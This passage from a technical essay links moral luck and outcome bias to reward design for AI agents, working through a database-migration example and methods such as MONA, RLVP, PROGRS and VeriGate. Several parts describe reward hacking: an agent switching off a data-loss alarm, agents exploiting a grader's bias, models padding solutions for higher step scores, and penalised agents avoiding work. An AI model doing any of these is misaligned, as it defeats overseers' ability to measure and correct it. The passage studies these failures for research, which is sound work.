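Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence, blame corresponds to the person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the result. A driver with no fault therefore deserves no blame, however terrible the accident. Bernard Williams, whose 1976 paper prompted Nagel's, described a lorry driver who kills someone through no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams calls agent-regret, which a bystander doesn't feel, and may want to compensate the victim's family. Williams thinks the driver has a special relation to the death that his innocence doesn't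 remove, but agent-regret isn't the same as guilt.

By this standard, the careful database agent resembles the faultless driver, and only careless runs that lose data deserve a penalty. But the product doesn't fit every case. When people knowingly gamble, Nagel thinks the result can turn the verdict from positive to negative. If the American Revolution had ended in bloody defeat and worse repression, its leaders would have had to blame themselves for what they had brought on their compatriots. An agent that goes ahead despite a 2% risk of losing the data is also gambling, so its precautions may not make it faultless.

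Nagel finds it more reasonable to judge a decision by the probabilities at the time than by what happened by chance afterwards. But he argues that luck also determines the situations people face, their temperament and the causes of their choices. If we consistently judged people only for what they control, as the Control Principle requires, there would be almost nothing left to judge.

### Responsible for more, or more responsible

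Michael Zimmerman accepts the Control Principle and tries to apply it consistently. He separates the scope of responsibility, which is what a person is responsible for, from its degree, which is how blameworthy the person is. If two men carry out the same plan to harm someone and only one succeeds, the one who succeeds is responsible for more things, but both are equally blameworthy. On this view, in the database case, one careful run has a loss on its record and the other doesn't, but both deserve the same mark for conduct.

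Zimmerman extends the argument to luck in circumstances, where it is harder to accept. He thinks that someone who would have collaborated with the Nazis, but happened to live elsewhere, is as blameworthy as an actual collaborator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an opposing case from the philosopher Hanna. Jenny grew up in an isolated utopia and never developed the traits that would help her resist tyranny. She would collaborate under a regime like the Nazis', but Hanna thinks she is less blameworthy than an actual collaborator. A developer can accept Zimmerman's view of luck in results without accepting his view of luck in circumstances.

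Even if results don't change what people deserve, they may seem to because they are evidence of fault. Suppose half of all migrations are careless, the owner can't tell which, and the probability of a loss is 0.2 for a careless run and 0.02 for a careful one. After a loss, the probability that the run was careless is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.02), or 91%. After a run without a loss, it is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.98), or 45%. An owner who is harsher after losses will therefore usually be right about how careful the agent was. But if the owner has read the log and knows that the agent took every precaution, the loss is no further evidence about its care.

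### How people judge decisions and accidents

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people judge a decision by its result even when they can learn nothing more about the decision from it. They grant that a bad result can be informative when the decision maker knew things the judge doesn't, and that it can improve future estimates of risk. Outcome bias occurs when the result changes the judge's rating of a decision even though the judge already has all the information the decision maker had.

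In one experiment, 20 students read descriptions of 15 medical decisions, including the relevant probabilities. In one case, a physician decides on a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the quality of each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating for the bypass decision was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Over seven matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher after a success. Each student saw both versions of a case, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect.

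*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Even the few dozen participants who said the outcome shouldn't count gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a death (0.96).

In experiments by Kneer and Machery, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who compared two stories that differed only in outcome tended to judge the agents equally blameworthy. But people who read only one story blamed the agent more when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they also thought the agent had been more negligent.

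This is a practical problem for anyone who grades an agent's work after the fact. A grader who knows that the data is gone may give fewer points for the same three precautions, and the loss then lowers the reward twice, through the penalty and through the reduced credit. The experiments tested people, so they don't establish that a language model used as a grader has the same bias. A developer can avoid the risk by removing the end of the log before the grader reads it.

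Results affect how much people punish an act more than they affect how wrong people judge it to be. In experiments from 2008 by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, reviewed in Kupfer's *Mental states* (2026), people judged an act wrong mainly to the extent that the agent wanted and expected harm, whether or not any harm occurred. Cushman, Dreber and colleagues studied punishment in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (2009), where one player divided $10 with another by choosing and rolling one of three dice. One die usually gave a selfish split, one a fair split and one a generous split, but each could produce any of the three. The second player could infer the first player's intention from the choice of die, and then reward or punish the first player. According to the Harvard Gazette's *What really matters* (2009), the result of the roll mattered more than the intention.

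*To Punish or to Leave* describes a version with two dice that separates punishment from partner choice. Some players could take money from the person who had rolled or give them more, while others could only decide whether to play the next round with them. The researchers predicted that accidents would affect punishment but not partner choice, because intentions are a better guide to what someone will do next. *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2018), a Harvard dissertation, reports this pattern, with partner choice almost unaffected by accidental outcomes. It argues that the two differ because the purpose of punishment is to change behaviour. In support, it reports that people punished accidents less when the person responsible could not control their behaviour.

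A penalty in training has the same purpose, while deciding which trained agent to deploy is more like choosing a partner. But these experiments show only that people punish accidents as if doing so improved behaviour. Whether punishing accidents would improve an agent's behaviour depends on how the agent learns.

### Many trials, few trials and disasters

Tomasik (2013), in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, argues that whether to penalise an agent for bad luck depends on how often the agent can try. In his example, Mariko's family catches fish and leaves them to suffocate. She volunteers to kill the fish by ikejime, a technique that destroys the brain at once, but 1% of the time she misses and the fish suffers even more. Tomasik gives suffocation a value of 0, a successful kill +1 and a failed one −1, so ikejime averages 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Mariko can count every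 failure as a full −1, without anyone deciding whether it was her fault, and still learn over many fish that ikejime is better.

This works only if a single failure changes her estimate only slightly. Suppose she moves her estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new result after each fish. One failure then lowers it from 0.98 to $0.98 - 1.98\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that is about 0.78, and she keeps using ikejime. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it is −0.01, which is below her estimate for suffocation. If she always picks the option with the higher estimate, she will never try ikejime again and never discover her mistake.

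When someone knows the odds, results only add noise. In Tomasik's example, tossing a fair coin sends one more chicken to a factory farm if it lands heads and keeps two out if it lands tails. Tossing it is the right policy even after a run of heads. With a single trial, results can also hide a mistake. Tomasik cites Noam Chomsky's view that the people who made nuclear war likely during the Cuban Missile Crisis should not escape blame just because no war followed. For rare or unrepeatable decisions, Tomasik therefore recommends judging conduct by its foreseeable risk.

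A training reward can do the same by replacing the penalty for actual harm with the expected penalty for that way of working. If $L$ is the penalty and $\hat p$ is the estimated probability of the harm, each run loses $L\hat p$ points whether or not the harm occurs. A careful migration loses 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 points, and a careless one loses 10 × 0.2 = 2 points. The table leaves out process credit and compares this rule with an ordinary outcome penalty and with Nagel's product, with fault set to 0 for a careful run and 1 for a careless one.

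| Run | Penalty for the loss | Penalty for foreseeable risk | Fault times seriousness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, no loss | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Careful, data loss | −10 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Careless, no loss | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Careless, data loss | −10 | −2 | −10 |
| Average for careful runs | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Average for careless runs | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The first two rules give each policy the same average reward, so an agent that has learned from enough runs will behave the same way under either. The product also favours careful work, but it gives a careful agent no reason to decline a job that is too dangerous even with precautions. To correct this, someone would have to count accepting such a job as a fault.

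The rules differ in how many runs the agent needs. With an outcome penalty, 80% of careless runs go unpunished, which slows learning more than the occasional penalty for an unlucky careful run. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the loss rates of the two policies, the difference between their observed rates after $n$ runs of each has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The true difference of 0.18 equals two standard errors, a common threshold for treating a difference as real, when

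$$n = \frac{4\,(0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.2 \times 0.8)}{0.18^2} \approx 22.2$$

So it takes about 23 runs of each policy to tell careful work from careless work. If losses are a hundred times rarer, at 0.02% and 0.2%, it takes about 2,700. Even with that many runs, the observed difference would fall short of the threshold about half the time, and reaching it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many.

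In both cases, the careless policy would lose the data about five times in those runs. If a disaster is rarer, the developer needs more runs, but the number of disasters stays about the same. Five lost databases may be acceptable in a simulation, where the records are copies. Where even one disaster is too many, a developer can't rely on outcomes to tell good conduct from bad, however little the runs cost.

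Small groups of runs make the problem worse. Suppose a GRPO group contains four careful and four careless runs, and the outcome penalty is the only reward. At the original loss rates, no run loses the data in about 38% of such groups, so those groups provide no training signal. At the lower rates, the share rises to about 99%.

Luck can also teach an agent irrelevant habits. When one of eight careful runs loses the data, it gets a large negative advantage and the other seven get small positive ones. These add up to zero, so steps that all eight runs took identically become neither more nor less likely. The update instead discourages whatever set the unlucky run apart, such as the name it gave the backup file. Over many groups of runs, these effects cancel out. Tomasik describes superstition in people as a by-product of this kind of learning, such as the belief that wearing a green shirt improves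 test scores.

A penalty for foreseeable risk avoids this noise but depends on the developer's estimate of that risk. Suppose the developer estimates a 20% risk of loss at 10%. After about 16 careless runs, the observed loss rate will typically be closer to the true rate than the estimate is. If the true rate is 0.2% and the estimate is 0.1%, this takes about 2,000 runs. Tomasik proposes a mixture for such cases, in which the learner starts from prior estimates and changes them slowly as results come in. He also warns that people can adjust a model to reach the conclusion they prefer, whereas a reward based on what happened is harder to cheat.

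### Why an optimal contract punishes bad luck

Economists have a different reason for penalising bad results, which applies even when everyone knows that the person did nothing wrong. The blog post *Don't punish yourself for bad luck* explains it with the standard model of moral hazard, in which a firm can't observe how hard a worker tries.

Suppose an owner hires a contractor to migrate the database and can't see whether the contractor takes precautions, which cost $900 worth of effort. The owner pays less if the data is lost. Precautions lower the chance of that pay cut by 18 percentage points, so a contractor who cares about average income will take them if

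$$0.18 \times \text{pay cut} \ge 900$$

A pay cut of $5,000 after a loss is just enough to make the contractor always take precautions. Both sides then know that any loss must be bad luck, but the contract still requires the pay cut. If the owner were known to waive it for bad luck, the contractor would have no reason to take precautions.

This arrangement costs the owner more on average than a fixed wage, because most people dislike uncertain pay and have to be compensated for it. If the owner could see the precautions, the owner would do better to pay a fixed wage for careful work and bear the risk of loss. The case for punishing bad luck therefore depends on effort being hidden. The post concludes that people shouldn't punish themselves for bad luck if they can observe their own effort, and should look for ways to measure it if they can't.

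One reader of *Don't punish yourself for bad luck* disagreed and would reward results, relying on repetition to average out the luck. The reader argued that people often can't tell bad luck from a bad plan or bad execution, and that rewarding effort makes up for bad luck but makes bad planning and execution worse. Another reader pointed out that effort is different from good strategy. An agent could work hard at every step and still choose a dangerous way to move the data.

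Outcome penalties have a different drawback for an AI agent in training. Standard training raises the average return, so the agent doesn't need extra reward for accepting risk. But luck makes the penalties noisy, and the developer needs additional runs to compensate. The developer also usually has a log of every command the agent issued, which an owner who hires a contractor may lack.

### When the developer can read the steps

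A log removes the argument for punishing luck only if it shows how careful the agent was. Suppose half of all runs are careless, and a careless run is ten times as likely as a careful one to lose the data. Suppose also that an automatic check of the log passes every careful run and, by mistake, one careless run in ten. About 9% of the runs that pass are then careless, but among runs that pass and then lose the data, the share is 50%. A loss is therefore still strong evidence of carelessness that the check missed, such as an untested backup. If the reward depends only on passing the check, training may also make that kind of carelessness more common.

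A reliable estimate of risk at each step would allow a finer division of the outcome. Let $p_t$ be the probability of losing the data after step $t$, given everything that has happened so far. At the end of the run, this probability is 1 if the data is lost and 0 if it isn't. The final penalty is then the expected penalty at the start plus all the changes along the way:

$$-L\,p_T = -L\,p_0 - L\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - p_{t-1})$$

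Suppose a migration without precautions has a 20% risk, and each precaution lowers it as follows.

| Event | Risk of loss afterwards | Change in expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent makes a backup | 10% | +1.0 |
| Agent does a dry run | 5% | +0.5 |
| Owner confirms the move | 2% | +0.3 |
| New server fails during the move | 100% | −9.8 |

The expected penalty starts at −2. The precautions raise it by 1.8 points and the server failure lowers it by 9.8, which gives the full penalty of −10. A developer can credit the agent with the 1.8 points and leave out the server failure. In the 98% of careful runs where the server works, that outcome adds 0.2 points, so luck contributes zero on average and leaving it out doesn't change which policy is best. Careful runs then always score 1.8 points more than careless ones, instead of only on average.

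This division needs an accurate estimate of risk after every step, which few developers have. Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, use a language model's judgement instead. They train teams of three agents that work in sequence, and a larger model, called a coach, scores each action from 0 to 10 based on the agent's role, the information it had, what it did and any error messages. In a data-science task, the last agent may be unable to continue because an earlier one didn't save a file. The coach then gives the low score to the agent that should have saved it, whereas a single score for the final result would penalise both.

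A team built from a 4-billion-parameter model got 49.2% of problems from a 2025 mathematics contest correct before training and 66.7% after. This before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of assigning blame to the right agent.

In the data-science experiment, the coach scored tasks that involved predicting a number 0.51 to 1.80 points higher than tasks that involved sorting cases into categories. In the second half of training, success on the sorting tasks fell from 56.2% back to its starting level of 43.8%, while success on the number tasks stayed at 87.5%. Li, Ren and Yan suspect that the agents had learned to exploit this bias, although with only six test tasks the pattern could be partly noise. Unlike luck in the outcomes, a consistent bias in a grader doesn't average out over many runs.

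### Penalising only harm that the agent caused

Sometimes a bad result has nothing to do with the agent. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, gives the example of Albert, who is camping in a dry forest. He earns 10 points for making his fire at a safe site and 20 for using an unsafe site that is easier to reach, but a fire at the unsafe site burns down the forest. He loses 100 points if the forest burns down, whoever causes it. A pyromaniac will burn it down anyway, so Albert scores −90 if he uses the safe site and −80 if he uses the unsafe one. Because the penalty applies whatever the agent does, it can't deter the agent, and an agent that maximises this reward learns to burn down the forest.

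Herlau proposes penalising the agent only if its action caused the forest fire. If the test were simply whether the forest would have survived had Albert camped safely, his unsafe fire wouldn't count as a cause, because the pyromaniac would have burned the forest anyway. The theory of actual causation allows the tester to change the circumstances before applying this test. If the pyromaniac had done nothing, the forest would have burned with the unsafe fire and survived without it, so an unsafe fire counts as a cause and a safe one doesn't.

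The method then measures blame by how much an action hastened the bad event. In simplified form, if $T(a)$ is the expected number of steps until the event after action $a$, and $T^{+}$ is the longest expected time that the agent could have achieved by trying to delay it, the blame is

$$B = 1 - \frac{T(a)}{T^{+}}$$

If the forest would have lasted ten more steps but lasts only one after Albert's fire, his blame is 0.9 and his penalty is 90 points. When the fire has several causes, the agent's penalty depends on the cause for which it is most to blame. Under the formula, the agent is also still to blame when a dangerous action takes several steps to do its damage, but not if it returns to safety in time. A driver who is usually reckless should not be to blame for an accident on a day when he drove safely.

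In a small simulation, the agent learned to assign a blame of 0.989 to making an unsafe fire and 0.002 to the pyromaniac's actions. With these values, camping safely was worth about 9.8 points and camping unsafely about −78.9, and the agent chose the safe site. It averaged −90 on the original reward, while an agent trained by ordinary Q-learning averaged −80. In a version where actions sometimes had no effect, the blame for an unsafe fire fell to 0.741.

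Herlau assumes that the designer supplies the causal model in advance, including how the agent's observations relate to each variable. Specifying such a model is manageable with one forest and one pyromaniac, but much harder for an agent that can run any command on a company's servers.

The method also addresses only some cases of bad luck. The database agent would not be penalised if a technician wiped both servers while it was still rehearsing the move. But if the agent moves the data carefully and the new server fails, its command is an actual cause of the loss, because the old server would have kept the data if the agent had declined to move it. Like Williams's lorry driver, the agent causes the harm without being at fault. Since the formula compares each action with the alternative that would delay the loss longest, the careful agent would have a high degree of blame and lose most of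 the 10 points.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

The most complete protection against luck is to reward each step before anyone knows how the run ends. *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, does this for an agent's earlier steps. It divides the reward for a step into an immediate part $r^I$ and an approval part $r^A$, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the agent's prospects. Training then maximises

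$$r^I_t + r^A_t$$

for each step separately. Ordinary training would also count the rewards of later steps, and here the overseer's foresight takes their place.

In the migration, the overseer could give the backup 1 point of approval because it lowers the risk of loss by 10 percentage points. That approval would stand even if the new server failed three steps later. The command that starts the move could still receive the whole penalty if the penalty for the loss is part of that step's immediate reward. To protect that step from luck as well, the developer would have to penalise foreseeable risk instead of actual loss.

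*MONA* is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. For example, an agent might switch off the alarm that reports data loss, so that a later loss goes unnoticed and unpunished. Ordinary training would reinforce switching off the alarm because it leads to a higher reward later. Under *MONA*, the step gets no reward unless the overseer approves of it. The agent could still deceive the overseer about a single step, but the paper describes that problem as easier to solve.

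However, an agent rewarded only on the overseer's judgement learns no more foresight than the overseer has. Suppose that testing the new server's disk would halve the risk of loss from 2% to 1%, but the overseer thinks the test is a waste of time and gives it a negative score. The agent will learn to skip the test, and later losses will not correct this. With an ordinary outcome penalty, the agent could discover the value of the test, although it would take about 1,200 runs with the test and as many without it to separate the two loss rates by two standard errors. A developer can combine the two approaches by checking the overseer's forecasts against actual losses and correcting the overseer, while keeping the losses out of the agent's reward.

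## What a harmful or failed run can still teach

The voiding rule stops credit from offsetting a loss, but it also keeps the agent from learning from the difference between careful and careless runs that lose the data.

### When every run loses the data

The cost is clearest in the group of two careful and two careless runs that all lose the data.

| Run | Plain sum | Advantage | Credit void after a loss | Advantage |
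| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful (two runs) | −7 | +1 | −10 | 0 |
| Careless (two runs) | −10 | −1 | −10 | 0 |

The plain sum gives the group a mean of −8.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so only the careful runs get a positive advantage.

A run that destroyed the customer records can receive a positive advantage without making the command that lost the data more likely, because all four runs issued that command and their advantages add up to zero. But the update can encourage harmful steps that only the careful runs took. If both of them also wiped the old server to free up space, the update would encourage that too. A developer can avoid this by attaching the credit to the words that carry out the precaution instead of the whole run.

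At the loss rates in the example, a group of two careful and two careless runs would have all four lose the data only about once in 62,500 groups. The problem matters where bad results are common. If careful runs lost data 70% of the time and careless runs 90%, all four would lose it in about 40% of groups. Failure is often that common on hard tasks, as Agrawal and colleagues found in mathematics.

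A right-or-wrong reward also discards information when a group has mixed results. *Learning from Failures* (2026) points out that every failed run in such a group gets the same negative advantage, however much of its work was correct. The voiding rule treats runs that lose the data the same way.

*When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists several options for groups in which every run fails: drawing more runs, discarding the group, comparing the failed runs, correcting them using the known answer, or bringing in outside guidance. *FC-SWE* (2026) trains software agents by restoring the code after a failed repair and starting a new attempt that uses the failed patch and the test results. Retrying this way requires a clean reset, which is easy with a simulated database but may be impossible with a real one.

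### Penalising conduct and rewarding results

Li and Shi developed *RLVP* for agents that act in the real world, for example by phoning a bank on someone's behalf. Such an agent gets few attempts, because every call is real. It may also succeed more often by breaking rules, such as a ban on calling outside business hours. The reward for a run is $R = O + \beta\Phi$, where $O$ is the outcome score, $\Phi$ is the process score and $\beta$ is a weight. The variance of the reward within a group is then

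$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

The covariance is positive if runs with better conduct also tend to have better outcomes. When every run has the same outcome, the first and last terms are zero, and only differences in conduct remain. In the group above, the credits of 3, 3, 0 and 0 have a variance of 2.25. A gate multiplies all four credits by zero, which removes this variance too.

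Li and Shi argue that most environments can detect bad moves more reliably than progress. A simple rule can detect that an agent started a migration without a backup, but judging whether half-finished work is going well is much of the agent's task. They therefore reverse the usual assignment of rewards and penalties, rewarding the result and penalising forbidden actions.

In a GRPO group, deducting 3 points for skipping the precautions has the same effect as giving 3 points for taking them, except when an agent declines the job. Losses aside, declining scores the same as careless work if precautions earn credit, and the same as careful work if skipping them is penalized.

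Unlike credit for precautions, the deduction doesn't make the agent accept more risk. But it makes declining more attractive to an agent that rarely finishes and often breaks a rule.

### Keeping the two signals on separate scales

Li and Shi normalise the outcome and process scores separately before combining them. The table shows the effect on the group from the beginning, in which two careful runs and one careless run keep the data and another careless run loses it. It applies the method to whole runs with equal weights, although *RLVP* attaches its process scores to individual actions.

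| Run | Outcome | Credit | Advantage from the plain sum | Advantage from separate scales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, no loss (two runs) | 0 | 3 | +0.75 | +1.58 |
| Careless, no loss | 0 | 0 | +0.19 | −0.42 |
| Careless, data loss | −10 | 0 | −1.69 | −2.73 |

When each signal is normalised separately, the careless run that got lucky no longer gets a positive advantage. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also normalise each signal separately in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, and they call mixing signals before normalisation "channel contamination". Their method beat GRPO in every setting they tested, but it includes two other changes, so the gain can't be credited to separate normalisation alone.

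One drawback of separate scales is that dividing the outcome scores by their own spread cancels the size of the penalty, even in groups where credit also varies. A developer who chose that size carefully has to restore it by giving the outcome scale more weight.

### What the penalty achieved

Li and Shi trained agents on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules that don't affect success, such as a requirement to read a file before changing it. Agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every run. Agents also trained with the process signal broke almost no rules and still solved most tasks.

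TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, was a more realistic test. A 4-billion-parameter model lost points for destructive commands, such as deleting a database. The figures are averages over five repetitions.

| | Outcome reward and penalty | Outcome reward only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations per run | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Tasks solved | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Productive actions per run | about 13 | about 4 |

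The difference in tasks solved is well within the variation between repetitions. The penalised agent did more useful work per run, so it didn't avoid violations by doing nothing. However, this model could rarely solve the tasks, and Li and Shi acknowledge that the result still needs testing on a more capable one. The experiment counted only the violations that the reward penalised, so it doesn't show whether the agent caused less harm of other kinds.

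A second experiment closely matches the group in which every run loses the data. An 8-billion-parameter model tried to repair software bugs that were too hard for it, so nearly every run failed. When trained on outcomes alone, it took about 1.5 productive actions per run throughout training. With credit for running tests and making edits, and penalties for repeating failed commands or leaving edits untested, it reached 6.5 in one repetition and 11.4 in the other. Some of this increase is unsurprising because the reward credited those actions, but the penalised habits also became rarer. The model learned to work more carefully from failed runs, but it still fixed essentially no bugs.

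### Four design rules and the inaction trap

Li and Shi draw four rules from their experiments:

- Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
- Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with credit for the correct action, such as making the backup before starting the migration.
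- Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the correct action early in training, if necessary by showing it examples, and that it can't satisfy the check without behaving well.

They tested the second rule on a 30-billion-parameter model that writes formal mathematical proofs. Penalizing faulty steps with no other reward led to the inaction trap, since the easiest way to avoid errors is not to attempt the proof. Adding credit for progress prevented this in only one of three repetitions. Credit for progress without the penalty worked in all three, and the most consistent version gave that credit only if the proof eventually succeeded. This is a point in favour of gates, which discard information from failed runs but make the remaining credit hard to earn without succeeding.

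Even a checkable rule can do damage if it has little to do with the task. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, Li and Shi penalised agents for breaking general rules about reading and confirming before making changes. The agents soon stopped making the risky calls that customers' requests required. Rules closer to the airline's own procedures prevented this but didn't beat training on outcomes alone. Working out which permitted change the customer wanted remained difficult, and no simple rule could check that.

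In another test, replacing the fixed rule with the model's own judgement of its conduct didn't help either. The model caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it flagged were false alarms. Agents trained on these judgements never solved the task and averaged 0.94 violations per run, compared with 0.38 for agents trained on the fixed rule. Results with the fixed rule varied widely between the three repetitions.

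Comparing failed runs also can't teach a step that no run contains. Li and Shi built a task in which the agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could write to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its instructions explained the rule, so it never received credit for doing so. Every method that relied on rewards alone failed completely. A single demonstration raised success on new versions of the task to 100%. Similarly, if a faulty disk makes every migration fail and no run tests the disk, neither the plain sum nor any other reward will teach the agent to test it.

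### Comparing failures only with failures

A developer can preserve information about failed runs without letting their credit compete freely with success. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a method called PROGRS. A process reward model gives each solution to a mathematics problem a score $S_i$. If the answer is wrong, PROGRS subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions in the same group:

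$$\tilde S_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right} \\ S_i - \text{mean of } S \text{ over the wrong answers} & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The final advantage is

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,\tilde S_i$$

In one example, the model had to maximise a fraction with four variables. It assumed all four were equal and got 3/4, but the right answer is about 0.81. Its argument was orderly enough to score 0.736. The wrong solutions in the group averaged 0.643, so this solution's bonus shrank to the difference, 0.093.

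The migration example uses one run of each kind and $\lambda = 0.2$. The outcome advantage is +1 for keeping the data and −1 for losing it. The two runs that lose the data have credits of 3 and 0. Subtracting their mean of 1.5 gives +1.5 and −1.5.

| Run | Outcome advantage | Adjusted credit | Final advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, no loss | +1 | 3 | +1.6 |
| Careless, no loss | +1 | 0 | +1.0 |
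| Careful, data loss | −1 | +1.5 | −0.7 |
| Careless, data loss | −1 | −1.5 | −1.3 |

Here the runs rank first by outcome and then by care, unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.33, when the careful run that lost the data ranks above the careless run that kept it. When all four runs lose the data, the outcome advantages are zero, so care alone determines the ranking. When only one run loses it, the average over losing runs is that run's own score, so its adjusted credit is zero. PROGRS therefore treats a careful run that causes a rare harm much as the voiding rule does.

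Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight attempts per problem and tested it on 500 competition problems. It solved 74.9%, compared with 68.4% when trained on outcomes alone. When they added the process scores without the subtraction, it solved 67.8%. A version trained with four attempts per problem solved 74.1%, but this fell to 63.8% when they subtracted the same average from right and wrong answers.

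The subtraction applies only to wrong answers, so it makes them less likely on average, and this probably accounts for some of the gain. The paper says that the subtraction reduces noise without changing the average update, which would be true if the same amount were subtracted from every run.

The results with a 7-billion-parameter model were mixed. PROGRS with eight attempts solved 81.5% of the same 500 problems, compared with 77.3% for the better outcome-only model, but it scored 57.0% on a set of contest problems, where that model scored 66.0%. With four attempts, PROGRS solved only 70.9% of the 500 problems. The comparisons also leave out the compute used to run the process reward model, which can add substantially to the compute needed for training.

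### Dropping runs whose process and outcome disagree

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) use process scores to choose which runs to train on and leave the reward unchanged. They are partly concerned about lucky successes. In one solution to a puzzle about a counterfeit coin, the model put coins weighing 3 grams on one side of a scale and 8 grams on the other. This made the comparison useless, but the model still gave the right number of weighings. Claude, acting as a judge, found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of a model's correct answers.

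Their filter, PROF, gives each run a consistency score

$$r^{\text{pro}} = (\text{average step score} - \text{length penalty}) \times r^{o}$$

where $r^o$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The length penalty applies to solutions with a single step or too many steps. The filter ranks right and wrong answers separately. It keeps right answers with good reasoning and wrong answers with poor reasoning, in numbers as nearly equal as possible. Training then uses the outcome reward alone. A simpler version filters only the right answers this way and picks wrong ones at random. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

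| Model | Outcome only | Weighted sum | Filter right answers | Filter both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

The weighted sum did worse than the outcome reward for all three models. In the Qwen runs, the model learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised its average step score. Most of the filter's benefit came from removing lucky successes. Compared with dropping wrong answers at random, removing well-reasoned failures helped the 7-billion-parameter model but hurt the other two.

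In the database example, the filter would tend to drop careless runs that kept the data and careful runs that lost it. The agent would then learn mostly from careful runs that kept the data and careless runs that lost it, and it would often avoid being punished for bad luck. But dropping a loss also removes evidence of risk. If careful runs lost the data half the time, a filter that removed most of those losses would make the careful routine look much safer than it is, and the agent might never learn to decline the job. When losses are so rare that only one run in a group loses the data, the filter keeps that run however careful it was, because the comparison requires a failure. If every run loses the data, the outcome reward is the same for all of them and filtering can't create a signal.

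### Using process scores only when every run fails

*VeriGate*, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, uses process scores only as a fallback. If some solutions are right and others wrong, training uses the ordinary outcome advantage. If all are wrong, a process reward model scores the steps. Each step $j$ of run $i$ gets the sum of the scores from that step on, which the method then normalises across the group:

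$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of $c$ over all steps in the group. Training uses process credit only when no run has a better outcome, so process credit can never outweigh a better outcome.

| Reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
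| Outcome only | 24.8 |
| Step scores on every problem, without the outcome | 21.7 |
| Outcome, with step scores when every run fails | 27.8 |
| Product of the step scores on every problem, without the outcome | 10.0 |
| Outcome, with the product when every run fails | 26.7 |

Limiting when process scores apply thus mattered more than how the method computed them. Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding the outcome reward to every step score, at several weights, but found no consistent benefit. *VeriGate*'s lead over the outcome reward is less certain, because most of it came from one set of contest problems, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose only from 42.0 to 43.6.

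Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting all the summed scores for a problem by the same amount, or stretching them by the same factor, does not change training. This rules out some ways of exploiting the scorer, but a model can still gain by padding its solutions. Suppose one failed solution has four steps, another has twelve, and every step scores 0.5. The first step's summed score is 2 in the short solution and 6 in the long one, while the average over all steps is 2.75. Training then favours the opening of the longer solution, although none of its steps is better. Wang and colleagues also warn that such sums can lengthen a model's responses.

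Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to agents in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*. When every run in a group fails, they rank the runs by the share of steps that led to an observation new to that run. An agent that opens different cupboards outranks one that keeps opening the same cupboard. This raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 86.7% to 92.2% in a simulated household and from 65.0% to 72.4% in a simulated shop. With plain GRPO as the base in the household, using the exploration score in every group lowered the success rate from 72.8% to 68.3%, while using it only in groups where every run failed raised the rate to 74.5%.

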